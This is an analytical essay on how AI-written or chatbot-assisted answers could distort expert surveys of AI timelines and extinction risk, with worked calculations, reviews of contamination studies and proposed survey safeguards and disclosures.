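Surveying the same people repeatedly only partly helps to detect AI-written answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave and the one in April and May 2026. The organisers could look for people whose writing suddenly changed between the two, but the panel began in June 2025, so even its first rationales may contain AI-written text. AI Impacts has a cleaner baseline for its estimates because it asked nearly identical questions in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

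The panel also decides the outcome of some of its own questions. In the spring 2026 wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and, if they do, expected that agreement by 2050. The question defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If panellists consult AI models when they vote, AI could influence the outcome as well as the forecasts.

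The 2024 wave of AI Impacts' survey could show whether answers changed as chatbots became more common. According to the FAQ, the results would be published soon, but the FAQ is still the newest post listed on the AI Impacts blog.

Interviews are much harder to delegate to a chatbot, though an interviewee might still repeat arguments she got from one. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which the interviewers could ask them to explain their reasoning. But 25 people are too few to estimate the spread of opinion in a field of thousands.

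### The people who did not answer

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues reached took part, so non-response could in principle distort the results far more than AI-generated answers. Of the respondents who received the survey's main extinction question, 47% gave at least a 10% chance. If nothing were known about the people who didn't answer, the share among all invited researchers could be anywhere from 7% to 92%. If models had supplied 3% of the answers, the share among the human respondents would be between 45% and 48%, whatever those answers were.

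The error from non-response is probably much smaller than the worst case. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Most characteristics they checked had no significant link with views on when advanced AI would arrive or how it would turn out. Women expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the sample.

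AI Impacts also looked at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the headline figure. It is weaker evidence about researchers who ignored the invitation because they consider such surveys pointless, since neither group includes them. In 2024 the organisers asked people who declined to take part for their reasons, but only 12 gave them.

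Other surveys show similar imbalances. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on risks from AI, made up 14% of those invited to LEAP but about 28% of respondents. Staff of top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Weighting the answers to correct for both imbalances hardly changed the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

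The choice of whom to invite can matter even more. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave an average 24% chance that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe, while the 100 most-cited AI authors gave 8%.

AI use could make non-response harder to interpret. Someone who would have ignored a 44-minute survey might accept if a chatbot can answer most of it for them. The response rate would rise and the sample would look more representative, but some of the added respondents would have contributed little of their own judgement.

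### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a 69-year difference between questions that sound nearly the same.

Wording may not explain all of that gap. Only the first question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and respondents to the second had just considered specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver. Some people may also reasonably think that an occupation is more than the sum of its tasks. But a simpler change in format also had a large effect on answers to the question about tasks. When people gave the chance of success by a set year, their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years,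 compared with 17 years when they gave the year for a set chance.

A few percent of AI-generated answers could hardly move a typical estimate by decades. Question wording affects the extinction estimates less than the dates. The survey asked about extinction in three ways, including one question about the next 100 years and another about losing control of AI, and the median answers were 5%, 5% and 10%.

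A more extreme example comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites it as evidence that question format can change an estimate 750,000-fold. Respondents gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage. When asked for odds of "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning, they gave 1 in 15 million.

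Bouchard doesn't mention who these respondents were, but according to Grace and colleagues, they were college-educated members of the public, not AI researchers. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers might show a similar effect, but that their training could make it smaller. AI Impacts adds that someone who really believes the risk is one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. This argument is reasonable, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI researchers.

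People whose estimates depended so heavily on the format in the experiment probably had no firm number in mind, so they may readily accept one from a chatbot. In the 2023 survey, only about 10% of researchers said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

### When the organisers misdescribe the answers

LEAP's first report misreported a survey result, an error unrelated to whether people or AI had answered. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would later choose each scenario as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The report and the launch post *Introducing LEAP* (2025) presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

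The two statements can mean very different things. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid, and that every panellist will choose "rapid" if it is and none will if it isn't. Another is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Both can answer 23%, although the second expert gives rapid progress no chance.

Bouchard and the pseudonymous blogger titotal pointed out the problem, and by December 2025 the institute had corrected its wording. The revised report says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

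Bouchard's second objection, which the correction doesn't address, is that even the slow scenario is ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Bouchard argues that without a less ambitious option, the question could push respondents towards expecting more progress. Murphy replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already happened. Both could be right, since people who disagree about what AI can do today will also disagree about what counts as slow progress.

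Experts can also be wrong about AI, which is a different problem from contamination. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a difficult coding benchmark in 2026, and 33% by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast was much too low, but the survey may still have accurately recorded what the experts believed.

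## How would AI-written answers change the estimates?

AI-written answers would barely change the estimates at the contamination rates that seem likely today. Even if models had written a fifth of the answers to the extinction question, the mean would move by only about one percentage point, though the median could rise from 5% to nearly 10%. AI-written answers pose a greater risk to experts' written reasons and to comparisons between successive surveys.

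### What the models answered

Kauk's 241 models came from 33 developers. On 6 November 2026, each model answered the extinction question five times at every reasoning setting it offered, from no reasoning to maximum effort. The 3,330 requests cost about $35, or roughly one cent each.

| | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 points |
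| 241 models, 2026 | 10.0% | 10.2% | 4.6 points |

Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their estimates but widened their 90% intervals, whose upper ends were 2.7 points higher at maximum effort than at medium effort. Newer models' estimates were no higher than those of older models, but they varied less. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among those released later.

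Kauk also asked the models for the most likely cause of such a catastrophe. Of their answers, 88% were loss of control over AI, 10% were competitive pressure, and almost none were malicious use. Researchers would probably be more divided. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 73% of respondents thought AI helping dangerous groups to make powerful tools deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two results are only roughly comparable, because the survey question was about concern over the next 30 years, not the main cause of extinction.

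### A survey in which models wrote one answer in five

Suppose that a share *c* of the researchers, chosen at random, had submitted a model's answer instead of their own. The new mean would be a weighted average of the two groups' means:

(1 − *c*) × 16.2 + *c* × 10.2

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, would be

(1 − *c*) × 23.0² + *c* × 4.6² + *c*(1 − *c*) × (16.2 − 10.2)²

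The last term adds a little spread because the two groups have different means. For *c* = 0.2, the three terms are 423.2, 4.2 and 5.8, which add up to 433.2 and give a standard deviation of 20.8.

| Share of AI-written answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.2% | 23.0 | 5% |
| 1% | 16.1% | 22.9 | Probably 5% |
| 5% | 15.9% | 22.5 | 5–10% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 21.9 | 7–10% |
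| 20% | 15.0% | 20.8 | 9–10% |
| 50% | 13.2% | 16.9 | About 10% |

The medians are ranges because the published summaries don't give every researcher's answer. They also assume that the models' answers are roughly bell-shaped.

If a fifth of the answers were AI-written, far more than the 1% or so that seems plausible for the 2023 survey, the mean would fall by only 1.2 points. The ordinary margin of error for a mean of 1,321 such answers is also about 1.2 points. Question wording affects the mean more. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists means of 14.4%, 16.2% and 19.4% for the three versions of the extinction question.

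This is an illustration, because a set of 241 models poorly represents the chatbots that researchers use. Most people would ask one of a few popular products, and AI researchers probably have access to the expensive ones. If a fifth of the answers came from models near the top of Kauk's price range, whose answers were typically about 13%, the mean would be 15.6%. Each of Kauk's figures is also an average of five runs, while an expert would probably ask once. His reliability figures imply a standard deviation of about 5.8 points for single answers, which barely changes the table.

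Other prompts could produce other numbers. Opper, an AI company, asked about 50 models for the probability of catastrophic, existential or suffering risks from advanced AI, and told them not to parrot someone else's estimate. It summarized their answers as 10% to 20%. Opper's question covered a broader outcome than Kauk's, so the higher range doesn't show that the models were sensitive to wording.

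The direction of the change also depends on who delegates. If the fifth of respondents who delegated would otherwise have answered 1%, delegation would raise the mean to about 18%. If they would have answered 50%, it would lower the mean to about 8%. Nobody knows whether researchers who delegate are more or less worried about AI than their colleagues. Models also do not always lower an average. At ICLR, reviews with more AI involvement had higher scores.

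### Why the median moves so easily

The median answer was 5%, so at least half of the researchers answered 5% or less. Another 47% answered 10% or more, which leaves at most 3% in between. With so few answers in that gap, a small group of new answers around 10% is enough to move the median across it.

If all the delegated answers came from one model that always gave 7%, the survey's median would be exactly 7% once they made up more than about 6% of all answers. With the more varied answers in Kauk's data, the median would no longer be 5% by the time their share reached about 8%.

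Asking a model for advice could have a similar effect. Suppose that a fifth of the researchers averaged their own estimate with a model's 10%. Someone who started at 1% would then submit 5.5%, and the survey's median would fall between 5% and 7.5%. Given how reviewers use AI, this may be more realistic than a fifth of researchers copying the model's number.

A median of 10% in the next survey would be weak evidence of contamination, because the median can reach 10% for other reasons. The question about losing control of AI had a median of 10%, though the share of researchers who answered 10% or more was only slightly higher than for the main question (51%, compared with 47%). The median was also 10% among researchers who took their first degree in Asia, but 5% among those who took theirs in North America or Europe. A change in where respondents studied could therefore have the same effect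 on the median as a batch of chatbot answers.

The share of researchers who give at least a 10% chance would change much less. If AI models wrote a fifth of the survey's answers, and half of those answers were 10% or more, that share would rise from 47% to about 48%.

### When old surveys answer new ones

A researcher who submits a chatbot's number may be repeating what her colleagues answered years ago. The results of the 2023 survey are public, so they could be in the models' training data, along with news articles and arguments about them. The new survey would then count the old opinions again as if they were new.

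Kauk's evidence that published surveys influence the models' answers is suggestive. He counted 18% of explanations as mentioning surveys, experts or similar sources, but he did this by searching for a short list of words, so "experts disagree" would count even if no survey had influenced the number. Explanations without those words could still rest on published estimates. The models' typical answer also matches neither the median nor the mean response to the 2023 question, so they aren't simply repeating one result.

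The higher estimates from more expensive models are harder to explain as repetition of published estimates. Kauk raises the possibility that more capable models may have some information about their own abilities, but he doesn't claim to have shown this. Shared training data could equally explain the closer agreement among newer models. He suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training to see whether its answer changes, which would be a much better test than counting words.

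If AI-written answers repeat the results of earlier surveys, they would make real changes of opinion look smaller at first. Suppose that models write a fifth of the answers to every survey and always repeat the previous survey's mean. If the researchers' true mean rises by 10 points and stays there, the next survey will show a rise of 8 points, and the one after that will show a total rise of 9.6 points. If models wrote half of the answers, those figures would be 5 and 7.5 points, so the estimates would take longer to reflect the change.

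A model whose answer never changes would be worse, because the survey mean would never reach the researchers' true mean. If the true mean rose from 16.2% to 26.2% while a fifth of the answers stayed at about 10%, every later survey would show about 23%.

Models' estimates did not rise or fall detectably with release date between 2023 and 2026. This is consistent with models giving a fixed answer, but also with models repeating AI Impacts' published survey results, since AI Impacts has not published a newer wave.

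The median could hide even larger changes in researchers' views. If a fifth of the answers were AI-written and all were exactly 10%, the median would stay at 10% unless more than 62.5% of the human answers were below 10% or more than 62.5% were above it. In 2023, 53% were below 10%, so many researchers could change their minds before the published median moved.

Even without AI-written answers, the median can stay the same while the distribution of answers changes. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have an "extremely bad" long-run impact. Between 2022 and 2023, the median answer stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of people who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

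Simulated respondents in ordinary opinion polls show a pattern that fits the echo explanation. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that a simulation came within about 2 points of a real poll on two heavily polled topics, approval of President Trump and voting intentions for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. (They published the report through Verasight, which sells surveys of real people.)

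Familiar political questions may also be easier to predict because the answers follow party loyalty, so memory needn't be the whole explanation. If memory does play a part, AI-written answers to a question repeated every year would be hard to notice, because they would look like last year's results. Errors would be larger on new questions, which have no earlier results for comparison.

### What models answer about dates

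The evidence on timelines is much weaker than Kauk's. Opper's *In what year does humanity achieve AGI?* offered six models a list of possible years. Three chose 2029, two chose 2028 and one chose 2030. The list had no option between 2030 and "2040s", so no model could choose a year such as 2034. The models were also debating one another, so their similar answers are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be.

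In another poll by Opper, with much longer periods to choose from, Claude Opus 4.6 chose "within 50 years" and said it was overconfident to expect AGI within ten. The options seem to strongly affect models' answers about dates, as they do people's.

The models cite published forecasts in their reasons. One model in the second poll cited AI Impacts' 2023 survey for a median of about 2040 to 2050. That fits the survey's forecast for machines doing every task, but the model left out the forecast for machines doing every occupation, which was 69 years later.

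*Value Leakage* (2026), a paper on how a model's own values shape its answers, reproduces one model's reasoning about whether AGI will arrive before 2035 mainly through larger language models. The model considered forecasts from Metaculus, prediction markets and the heads of AI companies before producing its own estimate. This is a reasonable way to make a forecast, but an expert survey is supposed to add information that those sources don't already provide.

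A few confident answers can change the estimated date a lot. AI Impacts turns each person's answers into a curve showing the probability that AI will have arrived by each year, then averages the curves. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. If a fifth of the respondents had copied answers from a model that gave a probability of nearly 100% for arrival by 2040, the average curve would have reached 50% in the year when the human curve reached 37.5%, since 0.8 × 37.5% + 20% = 50%. A straight line between the two published points puts that year at about 2041, six years earlier than the real result.

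AI-written answers that repeat old forecasts would shift the estimates in the opposite direction. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. If a fifth of the 2023 respondents had copied answers from a model that repeated the 2022 forecast, the survey would have shown a change of about ten or eleven years instead of 13. That is still a large shift, and readers would have drawn much the same conclusion.

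### Too little disagreement

Kauk's models agreed with one another far more than researchers do, and studies of other subjects find the same lack of variety. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that has run its own experiments, says estimates of public opinion made with AI tend to understate how much people disagree.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested whether a model can avoid this by imitating a particular person. The study gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work and change at work. Within a single questionnaire, the standard deviation of the answers was 1.19 points on the rating scale for the real employees and only 0.79 for the models. Variation within a questionnaire is different from disagreement between people, but having less of it would also make an AI-written questionnaire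 look unusually even.

The models got the general direction of the relationships right. On the team's overall measure of similarity to human data, the best model scored 0.81. A standard statistical method without a language model scored 0.82, and the same people's real answers scored 0.89.

The simulated answers were also too consistent. The team examined seven cases in which the human data showed no effect of one attitude on another through a third. The simulated data showed a statistically significant effect in four of them. A dataset with enough AI-written answers could therefore contain patterns that don't exist among people, as well as missing some of their disagreement.

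Neither instructions to avoid these biases nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap. A simple classifier separated the simulated questionnaires from human ones almost perfectly. An expert survey that asks each person for a handful of probabilities would give a classifier much less data.

A chatbot with no information about the respondent causes a simpler problem, because it gives people from different groups the same answer. In the 2023 survey, the median answer was 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. If a fifth of each group had pasted in similar numbers from a chatbot, the difference between the groups' means would have shrunk by about a fifth, and readers might have underestimated how much thinking about the subject affects the answers.

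### Four surveys with and without the suspicious answers

The calculations so far concern numbers, but *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) examines written answers. The team returned to four of their own surveys from 2025 and 2026, which had recruited mainly through Prolific. Three were about students and one about professional developers. Two researchers read the answers to the open-ended questions and flagged those that looked AI-made, mostly because they resembled one another in structure and phrasing. The team then repeated the analysis without the flagged respondents.

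The researchers removed 98 of 487 respondents, or 20%. The share ranged from 7% of the developers to 31% in a survey about "safe spaces" in education. The overall share is well above the 4% to 10% that seems typical of open-ended surveys on Prolific. More people may have used a chatbot because these surveys asked for personal stories, or the researchers may have flagged too many answers.

| Survey | Respondents | Flagged | Largest change in a closed question or background detail |
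|---|---|---|---|
| Technology education in the Global South | 81 | 19 | First in family at university: 40.7% to 35.5% |
| Students who cheat with AI | 145 | 29 | Black respondents: 29.7% to 23.3% |
| Safe spaces in education | 133 | 41 | Aware of safe spaces: 67.7% to 62.0% |
| Developers' use of language models | 128 | 9 | Think about models "often": 42.2% to 38.7% |

No percentage moved by more than 6.4 points, and de Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that the quantitative findings were generally stable. That is true of the totals, but the flagged respondents did not always answer like everyone else. In the survey on safe spaces, the percentages imply that 33 of the 41 flagged respondents (80%) said they were aware of such spaces, compared with 62% of the others. The overall percentage still moved by less than six points because most of the data stayed the same.

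The share of Black respondents may have changed for a more worrying reason. In the survey on cheating, Black respondents made up about 55% of those flagged and 23% of the rest. Dishonest respondents may have given false backgrounds, or the researchers may have mistaken some people's formal English for a chatbot's. The researchers say they never flagged an answer for its grammar or quality alone, but they had no record of who had used AI. If some flags were wrong, the cleaned data are less representative than the original.

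The written answers changed more. The team sorted them into themes, and in three of the surveys the flagged answers were heavily concentrated in one theme:

| Survey | Theme | Flagged answers in the theme | Other answers in the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe spaces | Learning through mistakes and questions | 14 of 41 (34%) | 6 of 92 (7%) |
| Cheating | Having a model generate code | 12 of 29 (41%) | 11 of 116 (9%) |
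| Developers | Making code run faster | 4 of 9 (44%) | 11 of 119 (9%) |

After the removal, learning through mistakes fell from the second most common theme in the survey on safe spaces to one of the least common. The broad conclusions of all four surveys did not change, but the researchers lost many of their most vivid examples, including a student's description of camping overnight in a library during a power cut.

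Some of this concentration arises because the researchers flagged answers for being alike, so the flagged answers were bound to share themes. The cleaned data probably still contain AI-written text. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys*, an earlier study by the same team, found that a detector missed several AI-written answers that had been lightly revised. The four surveys are good evidence that AI-written answers can distort numerical and written results to different degrees, but they don't reliably measure the size of either effect.

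Rare claims were the easiest to distort. In the survey on safe spaces, three of the four answers that mentioned pair programming, in which two programmers work on the same code, were flagged, as were all three that mentioned code review. Anyone reading the original data would have concluded that a few students saw these practices as a way to make classrooms safer, but only one unflagged answer supported that.

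The same could happen with the rationales in a forecasting panel such as LEAP. If five of 300 rationales make the same argument and three of those five came from a chatbot, readers may take the argument for the insight of a few specialists when it may only be a standard point that the model makes to everyone. Nobody could detect this problem from the panel's median forecast.

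## How can an expert survey be protected?

An organiser can keep invented experts out fairly easily by deciding in advance whom to invite. No similar measure stops real experts from asking a chatbot, so the organiser can only make this less tempting, try to measure how often it happens, and report results in a way that allows for any that remains. Most of these measures cost money, reduce the number of responses or strain the goodwill of experts, many of whom answer surveys as a favour.

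### Keeping invented experts out

The best protection is a list of invitees drawn up before the survey opens, like the one Grace and colleagues compiled from conference papers. But a list compiled this way omits knowledgeable people who don't publish, including some staff at AI companies.

Each invited expert should get a personal survey link, sent to an email address taken from a paper or an employer's website. If someone asks to use a private address, the organiser can first send a confirmation message to the institutional one. Independent researchers and people who have just changed jobs may have no institutional address, so they need another check, such as a short call.

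*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) recommends that someone the expert knows send the invitation, and that the team phone anyone who hasn't replied within three or four days. These steps are meant to get more replies, but a phone call also helps to confirm that the expert is real. Calling is practical for the 10 to 20 experts the guide recommends for a panel, but not for several thousand.

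Personal survey links weaken anonymity because the survey team could connect a name to an answer. An employee of an AI company may not want anyone to know that she puts the risk of extinction at 30%. Hemming and colleagues recommend codenames, encrypted folders and a limit on how long the team keeps the data.

### Making delegation less tempting

The easiest measure is to shorten the survey. AI use on Prolific was more common on longer tasks, and an expert who can finish in ten minutes saves little time by opening a chatbot. But a short survey collects fewer forecasts and reasons. One compromise is to ask some respondents to explain their answer to one randomly chosen question.

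Researchers should tell participants the reason for any rule about AI. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* suggests telling participants not to use AI tools or external websites because "we're interested in your genuine perspective". The ban on websites would make little sense for experts, who ought to check papers and data. A better rule for them might be: "Look up whatever you like, but please choose each number yourself, without asking an AI model for an estimate. We can ask the models ourselves, but we need you to tell us what you think."

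Estimates of how much such a rule helps vary widely. WULab's *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, a guide for a university's researchers, repeats a 2024 claim by Prolific that reminders can cut AI-assisted answers by more than 60%. Prolific's help page now reports a fall from 10.9% to 7.1%, about a third, and attributes it to Veselovsky and colleagues. But detector estimates from that team's experiment show a fall of only about an eighth. Rilla and colleagues warn that reminders can backfire by making participants more self-conscious, or more suspicious that others are using AI.

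Some experts may find a rule against AI-generated answers insulting, though other professions already have similar guidance. The Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) tells expert witnesses to consider carefully how using AI affects their duties. A rule that also bans AI help with wording would mostly burden second-language writers. The organiser can allow such help, or pay for translation so that people can write in their own language.

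**Asking about AI use.** The last page can ask how each person used AI, after promising that the answer won't affect payment. The options could be "not at all", "to find facts", "to improve wording", "to get arguments" and "to get the number itself", since "Did you use AI?" is too vague. People will probably under-report their use, especially after a ban, as they did in Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment. An organiser who mainly wants to measure AI use could leave out the ban for a random half of the sample.

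**Asking for something personal.** Prolific's help page recommends asking about specific, recent experiences, which a chatbot can't know about. A survey team could ask an AI researcher which result from her own work most changed her forecast. But her answer might identify her, so the team may not be able to publish it.

WULab advises recording whether people typed or pasted, but not what they wrote, and warns that checks based on IP addresses may conflict with European data-protection rules. Hidden instructions caught hundreds of reviewers using AI at ICML, but Prolific advises against them because they can wrongly flag people who use dark mode or assistive technology.

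**Live interviews.** Rilla and colleagues say that supervised live sessions offer the highest level of verification but need many more staff. At one hour per expert, including scheduling, 500 interviews would take one person more than 12 working weeks. Some experts would refuse to be recorded.

### Making experts defend their numbers

Structured protocols bring experts together to question one another's numbers. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a 2014 workshop that used one such protocol, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). Five experts estimated how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over in the UK would have in 2035. A SHELF workshop has four main steps:

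1. The experts review a dossier of evidence, to which they have already had a chance to add.
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median, then usually the quartiles.
3. The facilitator reveals everyone's answers, and the experts explain their reasons, citing the dossier where they can.
4. The group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

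A written record reports the arguments without naming who made them. The process is slow. The 2014 group spent the whole morning on training and evidence and started on this question at 14:15.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is easier to run remotely. Experts submit private estimates, see everyone's answers under codenames, discuss them, and then submit new private estimates, which the organiser averages. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce agreement. In an example from Hemming and colleagues, experts estimated the density of a starfish on the Great Barrier Reef. The first average was 10.16, although all but one expert had answered 0.50 or less. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

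Discussion can expose an estimate that an expert can't defend. It is less likely to expose one copied from a chatbot, because facilitators concentrate on contrasting answers and a model's estimate of extinction risk is usually an unremarkable 10%. The chatbot will also have supplied reasons that the expert can use to defend the estimate. O'Hagan tells facilitators that an argument isn't twice as valid because two people make it. This advice is especially important when both people may have got the argument from the same model.

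Nobody seems to have published a version of SHELF or IDEA designed to stop experts from delegating their answers to AI. Hemming and colleagues tell experts to "use all relevant information sources", which would now include chatbots, and allow about two weeks for the first remote round. IDEA is already used to study AI risk. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware with help from a model that could solve increasingly hard tasks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also uses IDEA, and takes the median of the first estimates to limit the effect of outliers.

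Recent adaptations of the Delphi method have mostly added AI to the panel instead of protecting the experts' answers from it. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses models as both panellists and mediator. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a "Real-Time AI Delphi" in which generative AI helps experts reach consensus. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* cites experiments in which panels that included models agreed faster. Faster agreement is little benefit if the purpose is to find out how far experts disagree.

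Two small changes to IDEA would probably help. The organiser could collect the first estimates during the opening call, when experts have little time to consult a model. After the first round, she could show everyone a clearly labelled estimate from a model. Hemming and colleagues already suggest holding back background information until then, so that experts don't anchor on it.

These protocols suit small panels and are expensive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that elicitation usually needs an experienced facilitator, and that few people know both AI and the field at risk. SHELF also produces a single distribution, so it can't replace a survey meant to show the range of opinion among AI researchers.

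### What panel companies promise

Organisers who recruit through a panel company are relying on its checks.

| Company | What it promises | What independent researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Identity checks with a live video selfie and a document; bot checks with 100% accuracy and chatbot checks with 98.7% precision in its own tests | 6.0% of 200 respondents failed at least one of Zhang and colleagues' five tests for AI agents |
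| Verasight | A mobile number from a paid carrier, a match with public records such as the voter file, location checks and a limit on surveys | 8.6% of 105 respondents failed at least one of the same tests |

These failure rates do not confirm or disprove the companies' claims about agents, because real people can fail the tests too. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* concludes that nobody has independently shown that the platforms' countermeasures work against people trying to evade them.

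Prolific's precision figure doesn't show how many AI-written answers the check misses. The company offers customers twice the cost of a response if an agent is detected in their study (Bradley, 2026, *The AI agent debate in online research*). It pays nothing if an agent goes undetected, and the guarantee doesn't mention people who paste answers from a chatbot.

Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) argues that the company's limit on surveys leaves "no upside" to building a sophisticated agent. This is plausible if the person only wants survey fees, but someone who wants to influence a result may still have a reason to build one.

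### Reporting a median when the contamination share is unknown

Suppose an organiser assumes that AI wrote at most a share *c* of the answers, but can't tell which ones. She can still put limits on the median of the human answers, in two steps:

1. The human answers make up 1 − *c* of the data, and half of them are at or below the human median. Those alone are 0.5(1 − *c*) of all answers. The human median therefore can't be lower than the observed quantile 0.5(1 − *c*), which is where it falls if every AI-written answer is above it.
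2. If every AI-written answer is below the human median instead, the share of answers below it rises by *c*. The human median then falls at the observed quantile 0.5(1 − *c*) + *c*, and it can't be higher.

For *c* = 10%, the limits are the 45th and 55th percentiles of the published data, and for *c* = 20%, they are the 40th and 60th. If AI wrote less than the assumed share, the human median still lies within the limits.

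These limits describe only the people who answered for themselves. Someone who delegated her answer to an AI also has an opinion, which could be on the other side of the median from the number she submitted. If the survey is meant to describe all its respondents, including her, the limits widen to 0.5 − *c* and 0.5 + *c*.

| Largest assumed share of AI-written answers | Median of the human answers | Median belief of all respondents, if all are real |
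|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5th to 52.5th percentile | 45th to 55th |
| 10% | 45th to 55th | 40th to 60th |
| 20% | 40th to 60th | 30th to 70th |

An organiser can also report what share of the answers AI could have written without changing a conclusion. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about 53% of the answers to the main extinction question were below 10%. The median human answer was therefore below 10% as long as AI wrote less than about 6% of the answers. For the median belief of all respondents, including any who submitted AI answers, the limit is about 3%.

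This fails for means, because a single answer can move the mean by any amount. If 99 people expect an event in 20 years and a chatbot answers one million years, the median stays at 20 but the mean rises to about 10,020. Once the data are in, the organiser can bound the mean of the human answers by calculating it first without the highest share *c* of all answers, then without the lowest share *c*. But she can't bound the mean belief of all respondents, because the people who delegated to a chatbot might have given any number of years themselves.

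Probabilities must lie between 0% and 100%, so if 10% of answers are delegated to AI, the mean could be wrong by at most 10 percentage points. For the extinction question, with a mean of 16.2%, that gives a range of roughly 6% to 26%, which is too wide to be of much use.

### What the methods section should disclose

*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* calls for a minimum reporting checklist and for analyses that test how contamination would change the results. For an expert survey, a reasonable list of disclosures would be:

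- whether the survey measures experts' own judgement or their judgement with AI tools
- the source of the invitation list, the number of people invited, and how the team confirmed their identities
- the payment, the median completion time and the dates, since the available models change quickly
- the exact wording of any rule on AI, and how respondents described their AI use
- each check for AI-written answers, its known error rates and the number of answers it flagged
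- the exclusion rules, when the team set them, and the results with and without the excluded answers
- the median under several assumed contamination shares

Hidden checks are an exception. The team could describe the type of check but withhold its exact wording until the survey series ends. WULab adds that people should review automated flags before the team excludes anyone.

Prolific's *Methodological justification pack* offers researchers ready-made text about its identity checks and monitoring. The text describes how the company runs its participant pool, but a reader also needs to know what the checks found in the study being reported.

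Other new checklists mainly cover researchers' own use of AI. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) is a consensus list for research that uses models, and its form, *Guide LLM*, includes a question about how much a person reviewed the model's output. *Let's Not Leave Probability Panels to Chance!* (Buskirk, 2026) recommends a similar disclosure tool for survey research. An expert survey should also report its researchers' use of AI if a model drafted questions or sorted the written answers, but that disclosure doesn't replace information about the respondents.

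### A survey of 500 AI researchers

The design below is for a survey of what AI researchers themselves believe about timelines and extinction risk. It assumes a 15% response rate, as in 2023.

| Part | Design | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation list | 3,400 authors, drawn at random from recent papers at leading AI conferences | About 110 hours to check addresses, at two minutes each |
| Access | A personal link to an institutional address, with names and answers in separate files | Some independent researchers and recent job changers |
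| Questions | Eight numerical questions in ten minutes; one rationale each from a random fifth of respondents, in any language | About 100 rationales instead of 500, and some translation |
| Rule | Look up anything, but choose each number yourself; help with wording allowed | Some annoyance, and fewer honest admissions |
| Payment | $50 each, or a donation to charity | $25,000 |
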